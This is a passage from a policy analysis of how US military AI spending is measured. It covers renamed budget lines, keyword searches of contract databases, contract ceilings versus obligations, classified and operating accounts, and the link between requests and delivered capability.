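The change of name affects the growth figures. DAWG's line has no amount for 2025, so the 242-fold increase from 2026 to 2027 is measured from the first year under the new name. The 2027 request is about 109 times the $500 million requested for Replicator, DAWG's predecessor, though this comparison is rough because the Replicator request may have included counter-drone work. The 2026 figure is more misleading, because it makes DAWG look like a new $225.9 million program when the Pentagon had requested more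 than twice as much for Replicator a year earlier.

Neither name shows how much of the money is for AI. The Pentagon chose seven companies to supply software for Replicator's autonomy and command and control. It also bought hardware such as the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Pentagon has published little about the individual systems, citing operational security.

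### AI without the label

DARPA's budget books also contain programs that most people would call AI, though the term never appears in their text. One is AIDA, in the renamed IT-04 project, which was meant to combine text, images and other media, spot contradictions and generate competing explanations of an event. DARPA requested $25.0 million for it in 2020 and described it as a "multi-hypothesis semantic engine". None of CSET's AI keywords appears in the description or the planned work, so a search of the smaller efforts would have missed it.

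Another program, HACCS, was in the neighboring cybersecurity project. For $22.5 million in 2020, DARPA was developing software agents that could move through hijacked computer networks on their own, find malicious code and disable it. CSET's autonomy search would have tagged HACCS, but its AI search would have missed it.

Weapons are harder to search for because officials usually describe what the weapon does. Konaev and colleagues cite a count of at least 154 weapon systems worldwide that used autonomous functions in some part of the targeting process. They also quote a description of a DARPA effort on automatic target recognition, which was to develop "on-line adaptive algorithms" and a way of training algorithms on new targets. The description fits machine learning but doesn't use the term.

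Some AI research has lost its label through reorganization. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) lists an element called "Machine Intelligence", and a footnote traces one of its programs to an earlier element. Two years later, "Machine Intelligence" was empty. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) shows that a program for automatic image analysis, which had received $11.9 million in 2012, had moved to an element called "Tactical Technology". An analyst relying on element titles would have wrongly concluded that machine intelligence research had stopped.

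Titles have changed more than stated goals. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007) describes computers that would "learn, reason and apply knowledge gained through experience". The 2018 and 2019 descriptions of IT-04 contain the same phrase. The phrase appeared first under "Cognitive Computing Systems", then under "Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation", and then under "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis".

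### How funders' wording changes

Grant solicitations, in which Pentagon agencies invite researchers to propose projects, provide a longer record of these fashions. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 solicitations issued from 2007 to 2023. They used keyword searches, grouped notices that agencies had reissued under nearly the same title, sorted passages by topic with a statistical model, and then read selected notices closely.

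Researchers found that AI had become a "durable frame", their term for a standard way of presenting problems in many fields. In one large university program, control theory, the mathematics of controlling how systems behave, had served this purpose in the late 2000s. Big data and network science replaced it around 2012.

The clearest example is a fellowship program for university faculty. In 2016 its neuroscience topic covered ways to help soldiers cope with sleep loss and too much information, as well as brain-machine links for recovery from brain injuries. Later notices asked for brain research that could inspire new kinds of AI, and for brain-machine links that would connect soldiers to AI systems. A neuroscientist who wanted this money had good reason to mention AI, whether or not the laboratory had worked on it.

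Researchers also influence funders. Widder and colleagues found that technical terms appeared in the notices soon after becoming prominent in academic research. When officials revised the notice for one social science program, they changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm.

In 2017 and 2018, some funding notices criticized deep learning, the method behind most current AI, for its "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it. This gave researchers a reason to leave the term out of their applications. Because the incentive to label work as AI has changed over time, it is hard to correct a long series of estimates with a single adjustment.

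This study is good evidence of what funders request but weaker evidence of relabeling. The researchers meant their reading to be indicative and did not count how often such changes occurred. They examined invitations, not winning proposals or later spending, so they couldn't tell whether a laboratory had changed its research or only its application.

### Which error is larger

No published study appears to have measured the net effect of these errors on estimates of military AI spending. Konaev and colleagues warned that their figures could be too high or too low for such reasons. Measuring the net effect would require applying the test to the kind of random sample needed for a validated estimate.

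Keyword counts probably overstated growth in AI investment around 2019 and 2020, when AI entered the titles of existing projects and new AI lines started from zero. Searches by title probably understate growth from 2025 to 2027, when the CDAO's development line and the Army's three AI lines fell to zero or nearly zero while related lines grew. This judgment is based on a handful of budget lines, most of them chosen because their names had changed.

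## What contract databases show

Contract records come from a later stage than budget books, when the Pentagon has committed money to a particular company. They add the company's name, a date and an amount, but the labeling problem remains because officials also write the contract descriptions. The records also cover software subscriptions and other purchases that don't appear in the research books.

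### What a contract record contains

Federal agencies report their contracts to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), a database run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. A typical record lists the buyer, the seller, a short description, start and end dates, and codes for the purchase and the seller's industry.

A contract has two dollar amounts that are easy to confuse. The obligation is the amount the government has committed so far. The ceiling, or potential value, is the most the government could spend if it used every option in the contract. Officials file a new record whenever they add money or change the terms, so an analyst has to add up the amounts in all of a contract's records to get the current obligation.

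FPDS doesn't record payments. For outlays, analysts turn to USAspending, a Treasury site that combines FPDS data with figures from agencies' accounting systems.

The FPDS search page closed on February 24, 2026, according to GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026), and was replaced by SAM.gov, the site where companies register to sell to the government. Users need an account to search contracts on SAM.gov but not on USAspending. The SAM.gov search covers all unclassified contract actions above a small-purchase threshold, according to GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*. GSA is also retiring the old data feed, so analysts who wrote programs to download FPDS data have to rewrite them (*Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov*, 2026).

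Before the contract search moved to SAM.gov, it left out Pentagon contracts less than 90 days old, according to GSA's *Product and Service Codes (PSC) Manual* (2025). GSA's notices about the move mention no change. If the delay still applies, a search on December 8, 2026 would miss Pentagon contracts from after about September 9, including those from the last three weeks of fiscal 2026, when agencies hurry to obligate money that is about to expire. The Pentagon's daily announcements of large awards fill part of the gap.

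The manual lists no codes for AI under research or IT services. Officials choose a single code for each award, based on the largest part of the purchase. In GSA's own example, a contract for $1,000 of lumber and $500 of pipe goes under lumber. AI software inside a radar would presumably go under radar. Industry codes don't help much either because technologies such as AI cut across them, as CSET points out.

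The codes also match the budget poorly. GSA tells officials not to count operational system development as research and development, although it is the largest activity in the Pentagon's RDT&E request for 2027. Long series based on the codes have a break in October 2020, when GSA retired 721 research codes and introduced 155 new ones.

### The same contracts, two growth rates

Contract databases have no code for AI, so analysts search the contract descriptions. The best-known counts come from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Its *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, published in 2022, covers five years of federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Of the 663 contracts, 504 had a dollar value. More than 95 percent of the money was for professional, scientific and technical services, and the Pentagon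 accounted for 87 percent of the value in that category.

The search probably returned some false matches. The three companies with the most contracts were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. AI Solutions had 56 contracts with NASA and 10 with the Pentagon. Some contract descriptions may have matched only because they included the company's name, and Brookings doesn't describe any check for this.

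*The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) repeated the search on newer contracts. Brookings added a third batch of contracts in May 2026. The table uses the dates from that update and covers the whole federal government.

| Contracts dated | Number | Obligated, $ million | Potential value, $ million | Obligated share of potential |
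|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | 261 | 355 | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | 675 | 4,561 | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | 7,200 | 91,800 | 8% |

TIME reported in 2024 that the Pentagon alone committed $190 million in the first batch and $557 million in the second. The claim that defense AI spending nearly tripled comes from these figures. The potential value of the Pentagon's contracts rose about sixteenfold, from $269 million to $4.3 billion.

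Nearly all the growth in potential value came from contracts with no funds obligated. Larson and colleagues found 226 new contracts of this kind with a maximum of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million each. Their maximums total $4.1 billion, or 91 percent of the potential value in the second batch. The researchers suggested that officials had set up these contracts at the highest value they were allowed to sign for, to leave room for later orders. They also concluded that the government was moving from experiments to implementation, which seems premature because an agency can't implement much with a contract it hasn't funded.

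The near-tripling is a better measure because it counts committed money. It compares contracts from about five years with contracts from a much shorter period, either 12 or 20 months depending on which Brookings study is right. Based on the dates in the table, and assuming the two batches don't overlap, the Pentagon's obligations per year rose about ninefold. People often misquote the near-tripling. Widder and colleagues, for example, write that defense spending on AI "nearly tripled from 2022 to 2023", which wrongly suggests a comparison of two consecutive years.

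The starting figure is doubtful too. Brookings' first study reported more than $1 billion in a single industry category. The second study gives the earlier contracts a potential value of $355 million and lists 472 of them instead of 663, without explaining the difference. If the first study's total was right, the $675 million obligated in the second batch was less than in the first, though over a shorter period. The second study also lists 657 Pentagon contracts, more than the 489 in the entire second batch, so at least that count must include older contracts.

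In the third batch, the Pentagon accounts for $90.7 billion of the $91.8 billion in potential value. Most of the potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what agencies will buy. Some of it may also be double-counted. When several companies share a ceiling, a database can list the full amount for each of them, and Brookings doesn't mention correcting for this. Obligations across the government in the third batch were nearly 11 times those in the second, or about seven times as much per year.

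### Other searches of the same records

Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) used FPDS data to count $4.0 billion in defense AI obligations over those three years. Obligations in fiscal 2024 were only 1 percent higher than in fiscal 2022. Federal AI spending peaked in 2023, largely because of extra orders under a few contracts, including a JAIC program on decision support for combat.

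Deltek's defense total averages about $1.3 billion a year, more than twice what Brookings found for the Pentagon in its entire second batch. The difference probably comes from orders placed under broad contracts. Agencies placed $3.5 billion of Deltek's $5.6 billion federal total through Alliant 2, an IT contract that many agencies share, and the descriptions of these orders need not mention AI. Deltek doesn't publish its search terms, so its count may also include work that isn't AI.

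If Deltek is closer to the truth, officials may have been adding "AI" to descriptions of work they were already buying, and part of the growth Brookings found would be relabeling. But relabeling can't easily explain all of that growth. Most of Brookings' third batch falls after the period Deltek covered, and the $7.2 billion obligated in it is large even for a search with many false matches.

In an exploratory project with the data company Govini, CSET found a much smaller total of $536 million since 2005, across 806 federal contracts that explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning. More than half of that money was in 2022. CSET considers this an undercount because it misses services in which AI is only one component.

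CSET also found that missing amounts can distort comparisons between agencies. The AI company DataRobot had twice as many contracts with the Pentagon as with the Department of Homeland Security, yet the reported value of the Homeland Security contracts was seven times as high. The Pentagon's contracts were more likely to lack a payment amount, so the Pentagon may not have spent less.

### Counting by company

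Another method is to count everything the Pentagon buys from companies known for AI. Toh and Ayoub (2026) did this in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Palantir's defense revenue rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in fiscal 2025. Defense revenue at Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous systems, rose from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in fiscal 2025.

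This is good evidence of growth, because officials can't create growth by rewriting a description, but it is weaker evidence of how much the Pentagon spends on AI. A payment to Anduril covers the airframe and motor of a drone as well as its software. The method also leaves out AI from companies that mainly sell other things, and those companies are far larger. Toh and Ayoub put Lockheed Martin's revenue for the same year at $76 billion.

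Hartung and Semler, writing in 2025 for Brown University's Costs of War project, found that five traditional contractors received $771 billion from the Pentagon over five years. If AI made up 1 percent of that, it would be about $1.5 billion a year, not far below the combined 2025 revenue of Palantir and Anduril. The real share is unknown, so company totals can't show whether most military AI money goes to the new firms or the traditional ones.

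Toh and Ayoub also write that AI-related program costs "could surpass $75 billion". Five of the programs they discuss add up to exactly that amount, although they don't present the figure as the sum of those programs.

| Program | $ billion | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Dome missile shield | 25 | Appropriation for the whole shield |
| Augmented-reality headsets for soldiers | 22 | Contract ceiling |
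| Army agreement with Palantir | 10 | Contract ceiling over 10 years |
| Air Force autonomous aircraft | 9 | Planned spending through 2029 |
| Cloud computing from four companies | 9 | Contract ceiling |

Congress had granted only the first of these sums, and AI is just one part of the missile shield. The headset contract went to Microsoft, which did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army later reassigned it to Anduril. The Pentagon had awarded $1 billion of the possible $9 billion under the cloud contract.

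Toh and Ayoub's "could" is therefore important. In a separate explainer, the Brennan Center writes that the Pentagon "has allocated" at least some $75 billion to AI-driven programs since 2016, a much stronger claim that the figures in the report don't support.

### From a $200 million ceiling to a payment

In July 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling". The four ceilings total $800 million, but when the Pentagon signed OpenAI's agreement that June, it obligated only $1,999,998, or 1 percent of its $200 million ceiling, according to the contract announcement reproduced by HigherGov.

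The estimated completion date was July 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted this short schedule with other large Pentagon IT contracts, which often spread their headline values over many years. Obligations would have had to grow a hundredfold in about 13 months to reach the ceiling by that date.

The last stage is the outlay. This is a fixed-amount agreement, so the Pentagon probably pays when OpenAI completes agreed pieces of work. Neither the announcement nor FPDS shows those payments. The first $2.0 million came from fiscal 2025 research funds, so under the usual time limits the Pentagon could make the final payment from that money as late as 2031.

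OpenAI also has a much smaller agreement with US Cyber Command, which HigherGov lists separately.

| | CDAO, June 2025 | Cyber Command, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Prototypes of advanced AI for combat and office use | "AI platform training" |
| Ceiling | $200,000,000 | $3,500,000 |
| First obligation | $1,999,998 | $3,500,000 |
| Product code | DA10, business software by subscription | U012, in the education and training category |

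The CDAO agreement's ceiling is 57 times as large as that of the Cyber Command agreement, but Cyber Command initially committed more money. The codes are also a poor guide, because neither agreement has a research code even though both are for prototypes and research funds pay for the CDAO agreement.

The contract documents contain much that database records leave out. The Intercept sued to obtain more than 400 pages on the four agreements, and describes them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on future AI, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own products. Later amendments added more work, but the government redacted the descriptions. An amended OpenAI document from February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside military commands.

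Obligations have probably grown since 2025 because of these additions, but The Intercept doesn't give their amounts. The amendments also led to a dispute in which Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks without limits on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned government use of Anthropic's services, and a federal judge overturned the decision in August. A total based on the original contract ceilings would still have included Anthropic's full $200 million throughout the ban.

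Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System has caused similar confusion. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling, the most it can spend under the contract, from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Tom's Hardware calls this increase growth in investment, and Toh and Ayoub call it planned spending.

For 2027 alone, the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for wider access to Maven, which exceeds the Maven contract's entire ceiling. The Pentagon may intend to raise the ceiling again or buy through another contract. The Army's agreement with Palantir, which replaced 75 separate contracts, also covers Maven licenses. An analyst who followed only the original Maven contract could therefore see its orders fall while the Pentagon's total Maven purchases rose.

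### Purchases that are hard to find

The four $200 million awards are other transaction (OT) agreements, which are generally exempt from the federal rules for ordinary contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that OT agreements don't always include the standard clauses that let the government examine a company's costs. Their database records can also be less complete. For example, the record for Cyber Command's agreement with OpenAI has "Not Reported" in place of an industry code, so a breakdown by industry would leave it out. The Air Force used a different arrangement, a "partnership intermediary agreement" with a nonprofit institute, to help develop a chatbot similar to ChatGPT.

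Money that reaches an AI company through another contractor is also hard to trace. Anthropic has supplied its models to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, and the main contract record would list Palantir or Amazon as the seller. Contractors report some information on subcontracts through a system that moved to SAM.gov in February 2026, according to Taft's *GSA Applications Consolidate Into SAM.gov* (2026). But a license bought as part of a larger product may never appear there as an AI purchase.

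Contract records also give an incomplete picture of cloud computing. CSET found 827 federal contracts that mentioned Microsoft's Azure platform, but Microsoft need not be the seller on record, because any contractor can use Azure to fulfill a contract. Even when the seller is clear, the record doesn't show how the military used the storage and computing it bought, which could run a payroll system or train a target recognition model.

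Buyers sometimes receive AI they did not ask for. GAO describes how GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor added a chatbot. The same thing can easily happen with military software, and neither the contract's description nor its price would show it. A single AI system can also involve several awards. The 13 AI acquisitions GAO studied at four agencies, including the Pentagon, involved 44 contracts and agreements.

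Public contract databases omit classified awards. Unlike most agencies, the Pentagon isn't required to publish an AI inventory, so GAO had to consult a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities to choose its Pentagon cases.

Because of these gaps, a careful count of obligations for contracts that mention AI is probably too low. False matches inflate the count, but they are easier to fix because an analyst can read the contracts that a search returns.

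### Contract records and budget books

Contract records show which company the Pentagon hired and when it committed the money. They are difficult to link to the plans in budget books because contract announcements usually name the appropriation but not the program element. For example, based on the announcement, the first $2.0 million for OpenAI could have come from either the CDAO's main development line or Alpha-1.

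Contract records also leave out the cost of the Pentagon's own staff and laboratories, which the budget includes. But they can show whether the Pentagon is using the money Congress granted, and they include AI software bought with O&M funds.

Contract records also appear later than budget documents. The 2027 plan for AI computing infrastructure would not show up in contract records until Congress provided money and the Pentagon signed a contract, and it might take another 90 days after that.

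## What classification and operating accounts hide

The defense budget includes classified spending, which public contract databases omit, but the public budget documents give almost no detail on what that money buys. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $58.7 billion in RDT&E for lines named only "Classified Programs", slightly more than its entire public request for AI and joint command and control. Some of that money is almost certainly for AI. Some unclassified AI spending is also hard to find, because military headquarters buy much of their AI software with O&M money, and the O&M books rarely describe individual products. The Pentagon's 2021 inventory left out both classified and O&M spending.

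### How secret money appears in public documents

Each list of research programs in the R-1 may end with a row numbered 999, which combines the secret programs in that budget activity. The Department of War publishes the amount and the organization that requests it, but no description. The table compares these rows, in billions of dollars, with other published totals for secret or partly secret funding.

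| Item | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Classified RDT&E, Air Force | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Classified RDT&E, Space Force | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Classified RDT&E, defense-wide | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Classified RDT&E, Navy (by subtraction) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Classified RDT&E, Army | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **All classified RDT&E** | **37.2** | **58.7** |
| Classified lines in "Other Procurement, Air Force" | 28.0 | 27.2 |
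| Classified lines in defense-wide procurement | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| National Intelligence Program (requests) | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| Military Intelligence Program (requests) | 33.6 | 50.0 |
| Air Force money for other agencies | 48.3 | 52.3 |

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some money several times.

Classified research grew slowly from $34.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $37.2 billion in 2026, then jumped 58 percent in the 2027 request. The Air Force and Space Force account for $20.5 billion of the $21.5 billion increase. None of the classified research request depends on reconciliation, unlike most of the public AI request.

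Final amounts can differ a good deal from requests. In June 2025, the Department of War asked for $43.9 billion in classified research for fiscal 2026, $6.7 billion more than the next year's table shows for that year. Outsiders can't tell which programs lost money, because the Senate Appropriations Committee refers readers to a classified annex for changes to secret programs. The Pentagon can also move classified funds during the year. Novelly (2026), in *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*, reported one such shift among classified Air Force funds in June.

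In the Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026), classified programs make up 69 percent of "Other Procurement, Air Force," although the name suggests an account for trucks and radios, which it also pays for. Adding the defense-wide row for classified programs brings classified procurement to at least $30.8 billion.

### Intelligence budgets and borrowed accounts

The government publishes each of its two intelligence budgets as a single number. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and for work that serves more than one department, such as satellite imagery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on intelligence budgeting. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations.

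Laws passed after the September 11 attacks require the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to disclose the total budget request for the National Intelligence Program. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives $81.9 billion, the same amount as its *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025). Agencies could have doubled their AI spending between the two requests by cutting other spending, without changing the total.

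The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* discloses only the total, $50.0 billion, which is 49 percent more than the previous request. The Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* notes that the Pentagon gave no public explanation for the increase of nearly $16.4 billion.

The Air Force budget includes much intelligence money that the Air Force does not control, which officials call "pass-through" or "non-blue" funding. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) quoted a Senate report that put it at about $22.0 billion for fiscal 2018, and suggested that some of it may go to the CIA. For 2027 it would reach $52.3 billion, or 13.4 percent of the combined Air Force and Space Force request, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*. Analysts should subtract this money before comparing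 AI's share of the budget across the armed services.

A Senate committee tried to move the pass-through money to defense-wide accounts in its version of the fiscal 2019 defense bill. The White House said the move needed more study, and the final law left it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on classified funding. The primer also lists $89.9 billion in "classified programs" lines across research, procurement, and operation and maintenance in the fiscal 2025 request, and notes that other classified funding may not carry that label.

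Some of that other money is in lines with a public title and amount but no useful description. The $2.4 billion request for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" is the most relevant example because its purpose mentions AI. The R-1 also has lines called "WALKOFF", at $227.2 million for 2027, and "Regarding Trench", at $29.8 million, but their titles don't indicate whether they fund AI.

Payment records offer no easy way to identify classified spending. The Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs* describes accounting guidance that would let agencies alter their public financial reports to protect secrets. The CIA supported the guidance, but the Pentagon's inspector general objected that it would make the reports less useful.

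### Finding a secret total by subtraction

The Pentagon did not always print a row for classified programs. *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (Harrison 2009) estimated the missing amounts for earlier years by adding up the published lines in each category and subtracting the sum from the category's published total. This residual was the first part of the estimate.

The Space Force's 2027 request for operational system development shows how this works. The total is $25.78 billion, and the 21 named lines with money in 2027 add up to $8.45 billion:

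$25.78 billion − $8.45 billion = $17.33 billion

The amount left after subtraction matches the classified row. The line numbers also skip from 68 to 72, probably because the Pentagon removed three secret entries from the public version. Subtraction is still useful when a document gives a total without all its parts. The Navy figure in the table was calculated this way.

Harrison then added programs with code names or titles too vague to reveal their purpose. This step takes more judgment, and it can change the trend. One of Harrison's examples in 2009 was the Air Force's "Special Update Program". The request for that line rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $5.1 billion in 2027. The classified line in the same procurement account falls by 3 percent, but the two lines together rise by 10 percent.

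A residual reliably measures how much money the public lines leave unexplained, but it doesn't show whether any of that money funds AI. The budget activity attached to it isn't much help either. At least 94 percent of classified RDT&E is under "operational system development", which is supposed to cover upgrades to existing systems. That could be accurate, or the Pentagon could be putting secret work of every kind in that category for convenience.

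### A range for hidden AI spending

An analyst can still work out how much the secret money might matter. Call classified research spending C, and choose a low and a high value for the share of it that pays for AI. Then:

low share × C ≤ hidden AI spending ≤ high share × C

The shares have to be assumed because no public record gives them. The budget shows only that hidden AI spending in these lines is between zero and $58.7 billion.

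A rough starting point is the Pentagon's public request for AI and command and control, which is $12.5 billion without the computing infrastructure. That equals about 4 percent of all unclassified RDT&E, though not all of the $12.5 billion is RDT&E. The table's low assumption is 2 percent and its high assumption is 20 percent.

| Assumed AI share of classified RDT&E | Hidden AI spending, $ billion | Compared with the $58.5 billion public total | Compared with the $12.5 billion without infrastructure |
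|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 2% | 9% |
| 4% | 2.3 | 4% | 19% |
| 10% | 5.9 | 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 11.7 | 20% | 94% |

Hidden AI research would therefore add between $1.2 billion and $11.7 billion. This is modest relative to the headline total, which is so large because of the planned data centers, but the high estimate would nearly double the AI request without the data centers. Applying the same shares to the $30.8 billion in classified procurement would add another $0.6 billion to $6.2 billion.

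Either end of the range is plausible. Secret budgets have traditionally paid for expensive hardware, which suggests a low share. Harrison lists reconnaissance satellites, the F-117 stealth fighter and the B-2 bomber, and half of the latest increase in classified research is in the Space Force, which buys satellites. But intelligence agencies collect far more images and intercepted messages than people can review, so they have an unusually strong reason to invest in AI. The Pentagon also doesn't say whether its public AI total already includes some classified programs. If it does, adding the whole hidden amount would count that money twice.

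The range is even less useful for measuring growth, because the public figures are equally consistent with a large rise and a fall. If AI made up 5 percent of classified research in 2026 and 10 percent in 2027, hidden AI spending would have more than tripled, from $1.9 billion to $5.9 billion. If the share instead fell from 10 percent to 5 percent, spending would have dropped by about a fifth, even though the classified budget grew by 58 percent.

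### Where Project Maven went

Project Maven, which had its own $221.2 million research line in the fiscal 2020 request, is a rare case in which outsiders can see an AI program move partly out of public view. It began under the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon split it up in 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over the image-analysis work, and other parts were to go to the CDAO. In October 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that the CDAO's part was stuck. Congress had passed only a stopgap law, which a senior CDAO official said was the one thing preventing the full transfer.

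The Congressional Research Service names the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) among the agencies whose budget lines include classified funding. The R-1's list of defense-wide organizations omits NGA but has an entry called "Classified Organization", with a 2027 request of $9.0 billion. That entry presumably includes NGA's research money, along with that of other intelligence agencies. An outsider can't find the agency's total, let alone separate its AI work from its other research.

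The CDAO's share used to be easier to see. The office probably paid for some of its Maven work from a research budget line for military intelligence. That line had $10.3 million in 2025 and has been empty since.

Maven then reappeared in the 2027 request as a large software purchase. The Department of War is requesting $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network combined. The R-1 lists $349 million for the Joint Fires Network under the Air Force and DISA. If that is most of the network's cost, close to $2 billion is left for Maven.

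Maven never shrank the way the funding under its name in the public budget did. That funding started large, almost vanished and came back at about nine times its original size. NGA kept developing the image-analysis software with money outsiders can't trace, while the Pentagon bought Palantir's platform through the contracts described in the previous section. The 2020 and 2027 figures also cover different things, since the 2020 money paid for developing algorithms and the 2027 money mostly pays for access to a finished product.

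### AI software bought with operating money

Operation and maintenance (O&M) is the largest part of the defense budget that AI estimates usually skip. The 2027 request is about $430.7 billion, of which $382.6 billion is discretionary, according to Dallas Express' *Behind Trump's FY2027 War Budget* (2026). The O&M budget books group this money by the activity it supports, such as the Navy's request of about $17.3 billion for base support. A headquarters that subscribes to an AI planning tool may record the subscription under general running costs, with no separate entry.

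Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, argued in July that military commands buy most of their AI software with operation and maintenance (O&M) money, as they do other recurring services, because the Pentagon's software pilot remains small. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI-enabled planning software to these commands and would benefit from the extra funding the article calls for, as the article discloses. This interest is a good reason to be careful with the claim of a funding shortage, but less of a reason to doubt the description of which account the money comes from, since a seller is well placed to know that.

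Operating money is also easy to redirect. Lackey points out that the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, drained the O&M accounts and forced the Navy to cut exercises and flight hours. AI subscriptions have to compete with fuel and repairs for the remaining money. In June, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $17.3 billion for military operating costs. The item closest to AI software was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no breakdown. A command could drop an AI tool to pay for fuel, or use emergency money to renew it, and neither decision would appear in the research accounts.

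If just 0.1 percent of the discretionary O&M request paid for AI software, that would be $383 million, more than five times what the Army's three AI research lines received in 2026. At 1 percent, it would be $3.8 billion. These shares are also assumptions, but better records could replace them because most of these subscriptions aren't secret. Contract databases already include many of them, and the Pentagon could ask its commands to report AI software separately without revealing anything sensitive.

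### Is the open record a fair sample?

The open budget is a fairly good guide to which large AI projects the Pentagon wants to pay for, because very large programs are hard to keep out of it. The Air Force's next fighter, the F-47, has its own research line with a $5.0 billion request, even though much about the aircraft is secret. Building $46 billion of data centers takes land, electricity and the support of Congress, so the Pentagon has to ask for the money in public. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which complains at length about hidden money, still calls the US defense budget one of the most transparent in the world.

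The public record is a worse guide to the most advanced work. The Air Force developed the F-117 stealth aircraft in secret, so an analyst who relied on open aircraft research at the time would have missed one of the most important developments in the field. AI could be easier to hide than an aircraft, because a small team can adapt an existing model for a secret purpose at little cost. Harrison also points out that the possibility of secret programs makes planning harder for adversaries, which gives the Pentagon a reason to keep outsiders uncertain.

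Both arguments can be right, because the open record can measure large purchases well even if it is a poor measure of what the best military AI can do.

Changes in the hidden share are a more awkward problem for a long series of estimates. In Harrison's figures, classified programs made up 13 percent of Pentagon research and development in 1995 and 25 percent in 2001. Suppose AI spending stayed at $10 billion a year while its classified share also rose from 13 to 25 percent. The open part would fall from $8.7 billion to $7.5 billion, and an analyst would wrongly report a 14 percent cut.

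The classified share of the Pentagon's 2027 research budget depends on what Congress funds. Classified programs make up 17 percent of the full request but 27 percent of the discretionary part. If Congress provides only the discretionary money, the budget will be much smaller than planned, and a considerably larger share of it will be classified.

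## Whether spending predicts military AI capability

Most people who cite AI budgets want to know what armed forces will be able to do. To predict that from a budget request, a forecaster has to assume that Congress will grant the money, the Pentagon will sign contracts, and the contractors will produce something that works. The forecaster also has to assume that military units will receive it in useful numbers and that it will make a difference in combat.

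Suppose each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance of success once the step before it has succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. This is only an illustration, since real programs often succeed in part, but it shows how a forecast can fail even when every step looks likely.

### What Congress grants

The JAIC and its successor, the CDAO, have the longest public record of any Pentagon AI organization. In the table, the 2021 request comes from Inside Defense, the 2024 and 2025 requests and the later plans from HigherGov, and the 2026 amounts from the Department of Defense baseline for reprogramming. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

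| Fiscal year | What the figures cover | Earlier plan | Request | Received | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | JAIC, research and operations | 34.1, research only | 290 | 278.2 | 96% |
| 2024 | CDAO development line | None | 615.2 | No reliable figure | |
| 2025 | CDAO development line | 595.9 | 371.8 | 330.3 | 89% |
| 2026 | CDAO development line and Alpha-1, without mandatory money | 380.9 | 451.0 | 404.9 | 90% |

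In the three years with usable figures, the organization received 89 to 96 percent of its request. For 2024, HigherGov lists an "enacted" amount identical to the request, probably because the Pentagon's 2025 budget had no enacted 2024 figure. Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, a history of the Replicator drone initiative by the official who launched it and her speechwriter, recall that the Pentagon released that budget a week before Congress passed the 2024 appropriations.

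Congress treated individual budget lines less evenly. In 2026 it cut $61.0 million from Alpha-1, the CDAO's new main line, for "insufficient information", and added $20.7 million for AI-ready data and an autonomy platform. It also cut $18.0 million of the $20.3 million requested for "Multi-Domain Joint Operations" for the same reason. A year later the Pentagon used that line to request $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence, so a forecaster had some warning that Congress might object.

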